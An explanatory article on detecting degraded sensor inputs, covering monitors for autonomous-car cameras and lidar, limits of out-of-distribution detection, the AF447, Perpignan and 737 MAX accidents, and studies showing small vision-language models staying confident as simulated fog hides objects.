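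The method is slow for a car. At about five scans a second, 100 scans take 20 seconds, and the monitor also averages its error over the last 50 results, or 10 seconds. Thick smoke can push the average over the threshold well before then, but thin haze takes longer, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. A separate rule raises an alarm when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. This rule is much faster, but it catches only the obvious fault of a lidar that has stopped delivering data.

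### Comparing sensors with each other and with a map

When radar and camera disagree, it is not always clear which one has failed. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes the same limit in a study of attacks. One remedy is to check each sensor against its own recent output, since a vehicle that the camera tracked for three seconds should not vanish. Another is to assume that one sensor is working. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that treats the radar as fault-free and uses it to find faults in the camera and lidar, which leaves the system with no defence against a faulty radar.

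Most driving systems with several sensors merge the data so that a good sensor compensates for a bad one. Possenti and colleagues warn that merging hides degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. The car may drive normally on its radar while the camera fails, and nobody learns that the radar has no backup until it fails too.

Designers can also compare the outputs of different perception models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that such a comparison found inconsistencies, but the evaluation was qualitative and did not test the automatic switch to a fallback.

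A car can check a sensor against a map, without needing a second sensor. The racing car in *AMZ Driverless* (2019) builds a map of landmarks and counts how often its sensors detect each one and how often they miss it when it is within view. It uses these counts to calculate its confidence that the landmark exists. The car accepts a batch of data from a sensor only if enough of the observations match landmarks with a confidence above 80%.

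On a public road, the landmarks could be signs and poles. If the map lists eight signs within range and the camera finds two, the view is probably poor, whatever the cause. This check tests the whole chain from lens to detector, which a dirt classifier does not. However, a lorry ahead can hide the signs, roadworks can remove them, and an error in the car's estimated position shifts where it expects all of them to be. Signs are also designed to be easy to see, so a camera may still find them in haze that hides a pedestrian in dark clothes.

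### Estimating visibility distance

Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones, so software can estimate the fog's density from how quickly contrast fades with distance. This requires knowing how far away the objects are. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) finds these distances by comparing the slightly different views from a pair of cameras.

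Estimating visibility is easier for a fixed camera, which can compare today's image with one from a clear day, than for a car on an unfamiliar road, which usually has no such reference image. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), an aviation dataset, separates methods that have a reference image from those that do not. In an earlier comparison that *AIR-VIEW* cites, the best standard image network estimated visibility with only 52% accuracy. Waymo (2022) combined its cars' sensor data, including detections of raindrops on the sensor windows, with measurements from dedicated visibility instruments.

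An estimate in metres is more useful than an alarm because the car can choose a speed that lets it stop within that distance. But a single figure for the whole scene can miss a local problem, such as glare that hides one lane.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

The methods described so far detect particular symptoms. Out-of-distribution detection instead flags any input that differs from the monitor's training data, so it may catch faults that engineers did not anticipate.

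Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on street scenes. They used large, general-purpose image networks to turn each normal driving image into a list of several hundred numbers, then fitted a probability distribution to the lists. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its numbers are improbable under that distribution. The monitor learned from normal images alone, so every kind of degradation in the test was new to it. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal images, the best combination gave these results:

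| Condition | Degraded images missed |
|---|---|
| Dense simulated fog | 0% |
| Light simulated fog | 36% |
| Simulated raindrops on the lens | 0% |
| Real rain, no drops on the lens | 35% |
| Simulated lens flare | 5% |
| Real snow | 4% |

The monitor did well when the image changed a lot but missed about a third of the milder cases. Some of those misses may be harmless, because perception may still work in light fog. The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car would have to combine many frames before acting, which would delay its response.

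Keser and colleagues also tested three standard monitors that measure confidence from the outputs of the network that labels the road scene. At the same false-alarm rate, these missed between 90% and 99% of the dense fog images, while an independent monitor caught all of them.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar images are the ones that cause errors. On images of Indian roads, the overlap between the labelled regions and the true ones averaged 43.6%. It rose to 49.4% when they kept only the quarter of the images that the monitor rated most familiar. Unfamiliarity is therefore related to error, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the overlap by only about six percentage points.

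*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor directly against perception failures. In 100 difficult driving scenarios, the perception network failed silently 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenarios.

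### Why no monitor can learn to catch every unlisted fault

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect abnormal inputs from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its type of model can reach. The same algorithm must do so for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions in a specified family. If a share *p* of inputs is abnormal, and the detector has a false-alarm rate *f* and a detection rate *d*, the error is (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *d*).

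Their first impossibility result applies when normal and abnormal inputs overlap. Suppose hazy images make up 10% of a camera's normal images and 60% of its degraded ones, and the monitor classifies all other images correctly. Let *p* be the fraction of all images that are degraded. The monitor's error rate is 0.6*p* if it passes hazy images and 0.1(1 − *p*) if it flags them, so passing them is better when *p* is below one in seven and flagging them is better when *p* is above it. Normal training images contain no information about *p*, so no algorithm trained only on them can choose correctly in both cases, however many it receives.

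The difficulty remains even with a performance measure that does not depend on *p*. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves similar impossibility results for the probability that a monitor ranks a random normal input as more normal than a random abnormal one.

Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and faulty images don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls into a gap may be an unusual normal image or a fault. Fang and colleagues prove this for models of limited capacity that can flag any given input and can also accept an unlimited number of inputs as normal. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that detection remains unlearnable in general even with no restrictions on the model and when the number of examples needed can vary from case to case.

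Further assumptions make it possible:

- **A gap between normal and abnormal.** If every abnormal input lies at least a fixed distance from all normal ones, a monitor can flag whatever is too far from its examples. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour method then works, provided the inputs lie in a bounded region and the normal data are themselves learnable.
- **Smoothness.** *A Closer Look* shows that detection is learnable if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of either one changes gradually.
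- **A finite number of possible inputs**, together with a large enough model. A digital camera meets this condition literally, but the number of images it could produce is so vast that the guarantee has little practical value.
- **A limited number of normal distributions and a compatible model.** For each normal distribution, some single model must come close to the best possible performance on the normal data and on every abnormal distribution that could accompany it.

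A monitor meant to catch faults its designers did not list must still assume something about them, usually that they will look very different from normal data. This is true of dense fog but not of a camera that has slipped by one degree, which still produces sharp, ordinary pictures. Only a comparison with another sensor or a map is likely to expose the slip. Normal driving data cannot confirm the assumption, because they contain no examples of the unlisted faults.

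The theorems concern the worst case in a family of distributions, so they do not imply that a monitor will miss any particular fault. The results of Keser and colleagues are compatible with the theorems. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers should build different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. For a car, that favours several specialised checks, supplemented by a general detector.

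### Partial, gradual and shared faults

Full blockage and heavy dirt are now easy to detect. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) placed white blocks of various sizes on camera images. The detector caught every block larger than about 12% of the image but was unreliable below 0.7%. A block covering 0.7% is still dangerous, because in an image 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high with a 50-degree field of view, a square of that size is about 118 pixels across and can hide an adult standing 35 metres away.

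The type of fault matters as well as its severity. *DRIVE-C* (2026) tested whether a baseline model's health score for a camera fell as twelve kinds of corruption became more severe. The score tracked underexposure and motion blur well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.73. Correlations were moderate, between 0.47 and 0.64, for fog, rain, glare and lens blockage, among others. The correlation for snow was only 0.29, and the score hardly responded to poor focus (0.12) or image-compression damage (0.09). The correlation for electronic sensor noise was slightly negative.

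A fault that worsens gradually has no natural point at which to trigger an alarm. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of four object detectors fell steadily as images got worse, with no sudden collapse. Wherever the designer sets the alarm threshold, the car's detector will already have lost some accuracy when the alarm goes off.

Monitors can detect slow changes better by combining evidence over time. *TRIM* (2026) tracks the internal activity of a lidar-based detector over several frames to predict missed objects, and it outperformed an otherwise matched monitor that used a single frame. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold. It monitors a car's predictions of how other road users will move, not its sensors,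 but it shows how much detection slows when the fault isn't known in advance. The monitor took 8.2 time steps to raise an alarm when it had an exact description of the change to expect and 12.4 when it did not, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable.

Comparing cameras cannot reveal fog or road spray that degrades all of them at once. Radar, a map or a visibility estimate can still reveal the problem, though lidar is less dependable in fog. Test results for such cases are scarce. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work had considered simultaneous faults only marginally, for example by adding noise to a camera and a lidar together.

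## Aircraft accidents that began with false speed or angle readings

Airliners carry two or three copies of their most important sensors so that computers can compare them and discard a bad one. This works well when one copy fails alone, but it did not prevent four accidents that killed 581 people: an XL Airways Germany A320 near Perpignan in 2008, Air France flight 447 in 2009, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019.

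All four accidents began with a false reading of airspeed or angle of attack. An aircraft measures airspeed with a Pitot probe, a heated tube that faces forward and registers the pressure of the oncoming air. The angle of attack is the angle at which that air meets the wing. A small vane on the fuselage measures it by aligning with the flow. Lift increases with this angle up to a maximum. Beyond that point the wing stalls, meaning lift falls even if the pilot raises the nose further.

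### Voting among sensors

The Airbus A330 has three Pitot probes, each feeding its own computer. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, describes how the flight controls combine the three speeds. Normally they use the middle value, so if the readings are 272, 270 and 97 knots, they use 270 and the false reading does no harm. When one reading differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, nothing in the readings shows which is right, so the computers reject both and switch to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections.

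A separate check triggers the same switch if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check does not depend on disagreement between the probes, so it can catch a fault that affects all of them at once, provided the fault is sudden.

The middle of three readings is safe against one wrong reading of any size, but not against two that are wrong in the same direction. How often that happens depends on common-cause failure, where one cause disables more than one sensor. Suppose each of two sensors fails with probability 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If a fifth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, the 10% consists of 2% shared and 8% separate failures, and both fail with probability of about 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or 2.6%.

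A third sensor exposed to the same cause helps little. The probability of losing all three is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent. The error from assuming independence also grows as sensors improve. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in a thousand and a fifth of those failures are shared, both fail on about one flight in 5,000, compared with one in a million if failures were independent.

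### Air France 447: the computers detected the fault and handed over

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 2:10:05 UTC, at 35,000 feet in an area of storm clouds, its autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, but in large numbers they can enter the tube faster than the heater and drain holes can remove them. The measured pressure then drops, as it would if the aircraft had slowed down. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

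BEA calculated the effect on an A330 at 35,000 feet if the indicated Mach number drops from 0.8 to 0.3:

| | Real value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed shown to the pilots | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True speed through the air | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

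The wind figure could have shown that the probes had failed and that the aircraft had not slowed, because no real wind changes by 279 knots in a few seconds. The computer calculates the wind by comparing the airspeed with the speed over the ground, so a false airspeed produces a false wind. The inertial sensors, which do not use the probes, would still give a ground speed of 431 knots. The voting logic in BEA's account compares the airspeeds only with one another and with their own recent values.

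That logic still detected the fault within seconds. The computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched to alternate law. The pilots heard alarms and saw a list of messages. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages about the lost thrust control and the change of law, both consequences of the fault.

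The crew noticed the bad readings but did not connect them with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known pitch and thrust. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet and lost speed. In BEA's simulation, pitch and altitude changed little without his inputs.

The cockpit displays may have made matters worse. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's steering, disappears when too few speed sources are valid and returns automatically when two agree again. At one point it returned for ten seconds with its vertical mode set to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. It is uncertain whether the pilot followed the crossbars.

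All three speeds were consistent again about a minute after the disconnection. By then the stall warning was sounding, and it continued for 54 seconds while the pilot kept raising the nose. The warning then stopped even though the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The computers treat the angle readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes need enough airflow to work and the designers wanted to avoid spurious warnings. When the pilot later lowered the nose, as stall recovery requires, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

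### Probes approved for different ice

JAR 25, the European standard that applied to the A330, required heated Pitot probes that could withstand the icing conditions in its Appendix C. Those conditions included only supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze on contact. One set of conditions extended to 22,000 feet and −30 °C, the other to 30,000 feet and −40 °C. Air France 447 was 5,000 feet above the higher limit, where BEA considered supercooled water improbable. The standard's icing conditions therefore did not include the flight's altitude or the kind of ice that probably blocked its probes.

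Airbus's specification went further than the law required. It contained 26 test points, 16 of them beyond Appendix C, and included ice crystals with an assumed diameter of one millimetre. The model of Thales probe fitted to Air France 447 had met this specification in 1998. But scientists did not know the size and density of high-altitude crystals precisely, and no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition that crews might meet. For example, if a test called for 190 metres per second and the tunnel reached only 161, testers raised the water concentration by about 18% so that the probe received the same amount of water, and they also adjusted the temperature.

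Airline service provided better evidence than wind tunnels that several probes could fail together. Between February 2005 and March 2009, Airbus learned of 16 incidents in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. Each time, Airbus concluded that the systems had worked as designed. It continued to classify the failure as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that crews were trained in the procedure.

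The approval thus relied on the pilots as a fallback, but their training differed from the real event. In Air France's simulator exercise, the speed readings failed at low altitude, and pilots told BEA that this surprised them little or not at all.

The European regulator, EASA, reviewed the incidents and decided in March 2009 not to make new probes mandatory. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France began modifying aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident. EASA ordered airlines to replace the Thales model that August.

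Regulators also later changed the test conditions. A US rule in force since January 2015 requires Pitot probes on new aircraft designs to work in ice crystals and in mixtures of crystals and supercooled water. EASA added an equivalent requirement the same year. The new conditions extend to −60 °C and specify typical crystal sizes of 0.05 to 0.2 millimetres, much smaller than Airbus had assumed. These rules do not automatically apply to aircraft types already approved, so an older aircraft may still fly with probes that passed only the earlier tests.

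### Perpignan: two frozen sensors against a working one

On 27 November 2008, the XL Airways Germany A320 was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed it without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered two of the three. The water froze during cruise. According to extracts from BEA's accident report published by the aviation writer James Albright, the two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning. The system missed the fault because both angles were normal for cruise and nearly matched.

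A later incident shows how such a pair can cause the computers to reject a correct sensor. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, describes the logic on the closely related A321. The computers compare each angle with the average of all three and reject a source that deviates too far. As long as they still accept sources 1 and 2, they use only those two for further calculations.

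If two vanes freeze at the same angle and the third reads correctly, the correct reading is twice as far from the average of the three as the frozen ones are. With two vanes stuck at 4 degrees and a true angle of 16, the average is 8. The frozen vanes are 4 degrees from it and the correct one is 8 degrees from it, so the computers will reject the correct sensor first. If the A320 used the same logic, its protections would have ignored sensor 3 even without formally rejecting it.

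The A320 did detect an inconsistency, but reported it as a problem with the aircraft's weight. In level flight, lift equals weight. BEA's Air France report gives this as *mg* = *KPCM*², where *m* is the aircraft's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *P* the air pressure, *M* the Mach number and *K* a constant for the aircraft. *C*, the lift coefficient, depends on the angle of attack, so a computer can calculate the mass from the speed and the angle. If the vanes that measure the angle are stuck, the computer's value of *C* stays constant and the calculated mass falls with the square of the speed. An aircraft that slows by 10% at the same altitude then appears 19% lighter.

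One A320 computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The difference between the two estimates produced the message CHECK GW (gross weight) on a cockpit screen. The crew did not notice it. If they had, they would still have had to work out that a weight message could mean a frozen angle-of-attack vane.

They then tested the automatic stall protection by slowing down and waiting for it to engage. The speed display showed the limits at which it should act, but the computers calculated these limits from the frozen angle readings. The displayed limits therefore fell along with the aircraft's speed, and the protection never engaged.

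The crew's check programme listed minimum speeds that did not depend on the vanes, but nobody called them out. The aircraft slowed through the relevant minimum, 107 knots, seven seconds before the stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The aircraft was at about 3,000 feet, although the Flight Safety Foundation says Airbus's manual set a minimum of 10,000 feet for the check.

The stall warning came from the third sensor. On the A330, the stall warning uses the highest valid angle, so it can sound even when the other two readings are low. This rule causes more false alarms than a majority vote, but it suits a warning that pilots can check before they respond.

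The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, in line with his training. But the automatic trim had moved the adjustable tailplane fully nose-up during the slowdown, and the system then switched to a mode without automatic trim. Nobody reacted to a message to trim by hand. The nose rose to 57 degrees, and the aircraft crashed 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

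BEA later recommended that suppliers test equipment under conditions that represent its installation on the aircraft, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The Pitot probes had also been tested under conditions that differed from those in use.

In the incident that the BFU investigated, frozen vanes instead activated the stall protection when it was not needed. On 5 November 2014, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 of an A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The angle at which the protection engages falls as the Mach number rises, and it soon dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected the correct sensor.

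The crew levelled off but had to keep pulling the control stick back. A failure message pointed to sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but it had no effect. The technicians then examined the angles the aircraft had transmitted and suspected the other two sensors. The crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection and restored normal handling 55 minutes after the trouble began. The next month, EASA mandated a new emergency procedure in which crews switch off two of the three units.

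### Boeing 737 MAX: a function that used one sensor

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing gave it an automatic function, MCAS, that moved the tailplane to lower the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. On any one flight, MCAS used only one of the two sensors and did not compare its reading with the other's.

On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor failed just after take-off. France's BEA concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault instead. The two accidents killed 346 people.

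Both aircraft could have detected the fault by comparing their two sensors, as the older Boeing 737-800 already did. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, the 737-800 displays the message AOA DISAGREE, without a sound, when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. Boeing intended the MAX to have this alert too, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither accident aircraft had. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, because MCAS did not use the comparison.

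The pilots saw the effects of the false readings instead. On the Ethiopian flight, a caution light came on and the captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall. Meanwhile, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

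The Ethiopian crew had the instructions that Boeing issued after the first accident. They cut power to the motor that moved the tailplane, as instructed, but they were flying too fast to move the tailplane by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

Boeing's redesign, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This is a form of abstention, and it works because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. Abstaining is not enough when speed readings disagree, because pilots still need a speed or some substitute for it.

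### Calculated speed and angle as backups

The lift equation behind the weight message at Perpignan can also provide such a substitute. Given the mass, air pressure and angle of attack, a computer can solve it for the speed, *M* = √(*mg*/*KPC*), without using the Pitot probes. If the speed is reliable but the angle is in doubt, the computer can solve for *C* and estimate the angle from it. Engineers call the results synthetic airspeed and synthetic angle of attack. The calculation needs corrections for turns and flap settings, and it becomes unreliable once the wing stalls.

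Synthetic airspeed is already in service. The Boeing 787 can display a speed derived from the angle of attack when its normal air data fail. On the A320 and A330, Airbus first offered a coloured scale that showed whether the aircraft was too fast or too slow, but crews had to switch off all three air data units to see it. Newer Airbus systems display a backup speed in knots.

Such a display would have given the Air France crew a usable speed while the probes were blocked, because the aircraft's angle sensors still worked. At Perpignan, a speed calculated from the two frozen vanes would have been wrong, but an angle calculated from the measured speed would have shown that the vanes were wrong, since the aircraft could not have stayed level at 99 knots with an angle of attack of 4 degrees.

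Synthetic angle of attack has been slower to arrive. After the MAX accidents, EASA pressed Boeing for a third source of angle data, and Boeing developed a calculated one for the largest version, the MAX 10. A US law passed in December 2022 requires airlines to install the system on their existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

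## Vision-language models as fog thickens

An aircraft's computers can compare three speed readings, but a vision-language model usually gets one picture and a question, with nothing to check the picture against. Fauzan and Surya tested whether the model's confidence and its tendency to abstain can warn of a bad picture. They thickened simulated fog until nothing was visible.

### Measuring fog in metres

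In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a test that applies common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog to photographs at five severities. The same year, Ovadia and colleagues showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model's confidence becomes less reliable as its inputs drift from its training data, and that calibrating the model beforehand does not fully fix this.

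A severity of 3 has no physical unit, so nobody can compare it with the reading of a visibility sensor. Fauzan and Surya instead graded fog by its visibility *V*, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. If an object is *z* metres away, the share of its light that reaches the camera is

*t* = exp(−3.912 *z*/*V*)

The constant is the natural logarithm of 50, so *t* is 2% when *z* = *V*. The fog's uniform glow makes up the remaining share, 1 − *t*.

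The typical scene in the experiment was 13.8 metres deep. When visibility is 62.5 m, 42% of the light from an object at that distance reaches the camera. The share falls to 3% when visibility is 15.6 m and 0.1% when it is 7.8 m. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour, too few to record a contrast of 0.1%, so the object does not appear in the file at 7.8 m visibility.

The experiment used 1,000 everyday photographs that contained a vehicle or another outdoor object. A neural network estimated the distance of each part of the scene, and the researchers added the amount of fog that the law predicts for that distance. They used eight visibilities, halving each time from 250 m to 1.95 m. They then drew a red box around one object, on top of the fog so that the object's position stayed visible, and asked the model to identify the object from four options. Guessing would score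 25%.

Five open models, whose weights anyone can download, took the test. They had 2 to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two of them saw only the first 600 and the first 400 photographs. The researchers recorded four things:

- the model's answer
- its internal confidence, here the probability it gave to the chosen option
- its stated confidence, from 0 to 100
- whether it abstained when a second prompt added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide"

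A third prompt offered "I don't know" instead.

### Confident guesses

The results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, show the pattern:

| Visibility | Light arriving from 13.8 m | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Abstains ("too unclear") | Abstains ("I don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 42% | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
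| 31.3 m | 18% | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 3% | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 0.1% | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | almost none | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | almost none | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

All five models stayed about as accurate as they were without fog until visibility fell to 62.5 m, and then their accuracy dropped sharply. It had fallen halfway to chance by a visibility of 12.1 to 15.9 m, depending on the model. At 1.95 m every model was guessing, yet four of the five still had an average internal confidence of 68% to 84% and an average stated confidence of 61% to 100%. When visibility was 15.6 m or less, three of these models were right only 45% to 50% of the time on answers with an internal confidence of at least 90%. The 45% to 50% range covers both the fog images and a second set that simulated water.

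Fauzan and Surya summarise the gap as a "blind-spot width", which compares the visibility at which accuracy falls halfway to chance with the visibility at which confidence does. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy was halfway to chance at 12.4 m. Internal confidence would be halfway at about 62%, but it never fell below 80%, so the visibility at which it gets there, if any, is below 1.95 m. The blind spot therefore spans at least a factor of 6.4 (12.4/1.95), which the paper reports as a base-10 logarithm, 0.80. The smallest factor among the four confident models was 6.2.

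These factors are lower bounds set by the densest fog tested. On a plain grey image, which is what infinitely thick fog would produce, Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence was still 82%, and the other three confident models were also about as confident as in the densest fog. Thicker fog would probably not have lowered their confidence to the halfway point.

The fifth model, SmolVLM2, was under-confident. Without fog, it was right 85% of the time, but its internal confidence was 70%. As the fog thickened, its accuracy fell to chance and its internal confidence fell to 38%. Because it responded to the fog, this measure would be a better monitor than the other four models' internal confidence, despite its poor calibration on clear pictures. SmolVLM2 never stated a confidence that the researchers' software could read.

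The distances in metres depend on the network's depth estimates, which nobody checked against real measurements. If every object were really twice as far away, the critical visibilities would double and the blind-spot factors would stay the same. The fog law depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so the problem can also occur with more distant objects in fog that people would drive in. An object 60 m away would be as faint at a visibility of 53 to 69 m as one 13.8 m away is at 12 to 16 m. It would also look smaller, so a model might fail to recognise it in even thinner fog.

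In the underwater images, accuracy had fallen halfway to chance at visibilities of 20.5 to 38.6 m, and the same four models stayed confident. These visibilities cannot be compared with those in fog because they apply only to blue light. Pure water absorbs red light 28 times as strongly as blue. At a visibility of 62.5 m, 42% of the blue light from an object 13.8 m away would remain, along with 1.5% of the green and almost none of the red. The simulation left out silt and other particles, so it does not represent a murky harbour.

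### What an option to abstain changes

The four confident models often abstained when the option mentioned an unclear image. At 7.8 m in fog, they chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. Abstention rose at about the same visibility as accuracy fell, or slightly earlier. Replacing the option with "I don't know" made little difference for three of them, but Qwen3-VL-2B's abstention rate dropped from 85% to 53%, and under water it never exceeded 30%. SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of the fog-free photographs, so its choice is useless as a warning.

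Abstaining also reduces the number of correct answers. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 74% of the questions correctly when it had to answer, but it abstained on 64% when it could. Only 26% of its forced answers were wrong, so it abstained on at least 38% of all the questions despite having answered them correctly when forced to.

The form of the question mattered even more than the wording of the option. In a second task, Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box belonged to a given category, such as a car. In dense fog the four confident models answered "No" almost every time, with an internal confidence of 92% to 100%. When the correct answer was "Yes", three of them gave it at most 1% of the time at 1.95 m. They could also say that the image was too unclear, but at 7.8 m they did so for at most 10% of the questions. The task resembles a safety check such as "Is there a pedestrian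 ahead?", where a confident "No" is the most dangerous error.

Telling Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low confidence rating if the image was too unclear did not help on the four-option task. Its average stated confidence at 1.95 m was 96% with the instruction and 90% without it.

### Why standard tests miss the failure

Fauzan and Surya also ran the five models on ImageNet-C's fog. They calculated that its five severities correspond to visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, all well above the range in which the models failed. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its fog-free value at every severity, so a developer who relied on this test would conclude that the models cope with fog.

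The conversion to metres is approximate. It matches images by how much contrast they keep, a measure the researchers adopted after their planned one failed. The accuracy figures do not depend on this conversion, and they agree with earlier work. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of fog to three older models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One model's score for reading text in pictures fell from 77.9 to 73.7, while another's score on visual mathematics rose from 26.5 to 30.7. Mixed and mostly small changes are unsurprising if the fog hides little that the models need, though Xing and colleagues treat the gains as a paradox.

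A test can also be too mild because of how a model prepares its input. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) showed models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and measured how often the answers followed the picture and how often they followed the expectation. Three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across, which removes most of the blur or noise from a large photograph, so damaging the full-size picture had almost no effect on them. Applying the same levels of damage after shrinking made them clearly less likely to report what the picture showed.

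### Internal and stated confidence

Other studies have found internal confidence more useful than the fog experiment suggests. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, at three severities each. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

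For Qwen2-VL-2B, internal confidence had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. Stated confidence usually had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance level, and its average stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. But many of these scores rest on very few errors. The model was right on 99% of clean photographs, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on a single wrong answer. The evidence is better for severe glare, where the model made about 13 errors and the AUROC was 0.91. The second model, SmolVLM, had weaker scores, several of which could be due to chance.

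Neither internal nor stated confidence was a useful warning in the darkest photographs, where brightness was 15% of normal. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, while its internal confidence fell by about six percentage points and its stated confidence by three. The AUROC of internal confidence was 0.62, not clearly better than guessing.

Ferdous then tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a model's confidence by a factor fitted on clean data. It cut the calibration error on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756. The model had been slightly under-confident on clean photographs, so the correction raised its confidence everywhere, including where it was mostly wrong. Ovadia and colleagues had described this weakness in 2019.

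A follow-up by Ferdous (2026), *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested whether larger models give better warnings. It used the same kinds of damage and also measured the effect of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
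| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

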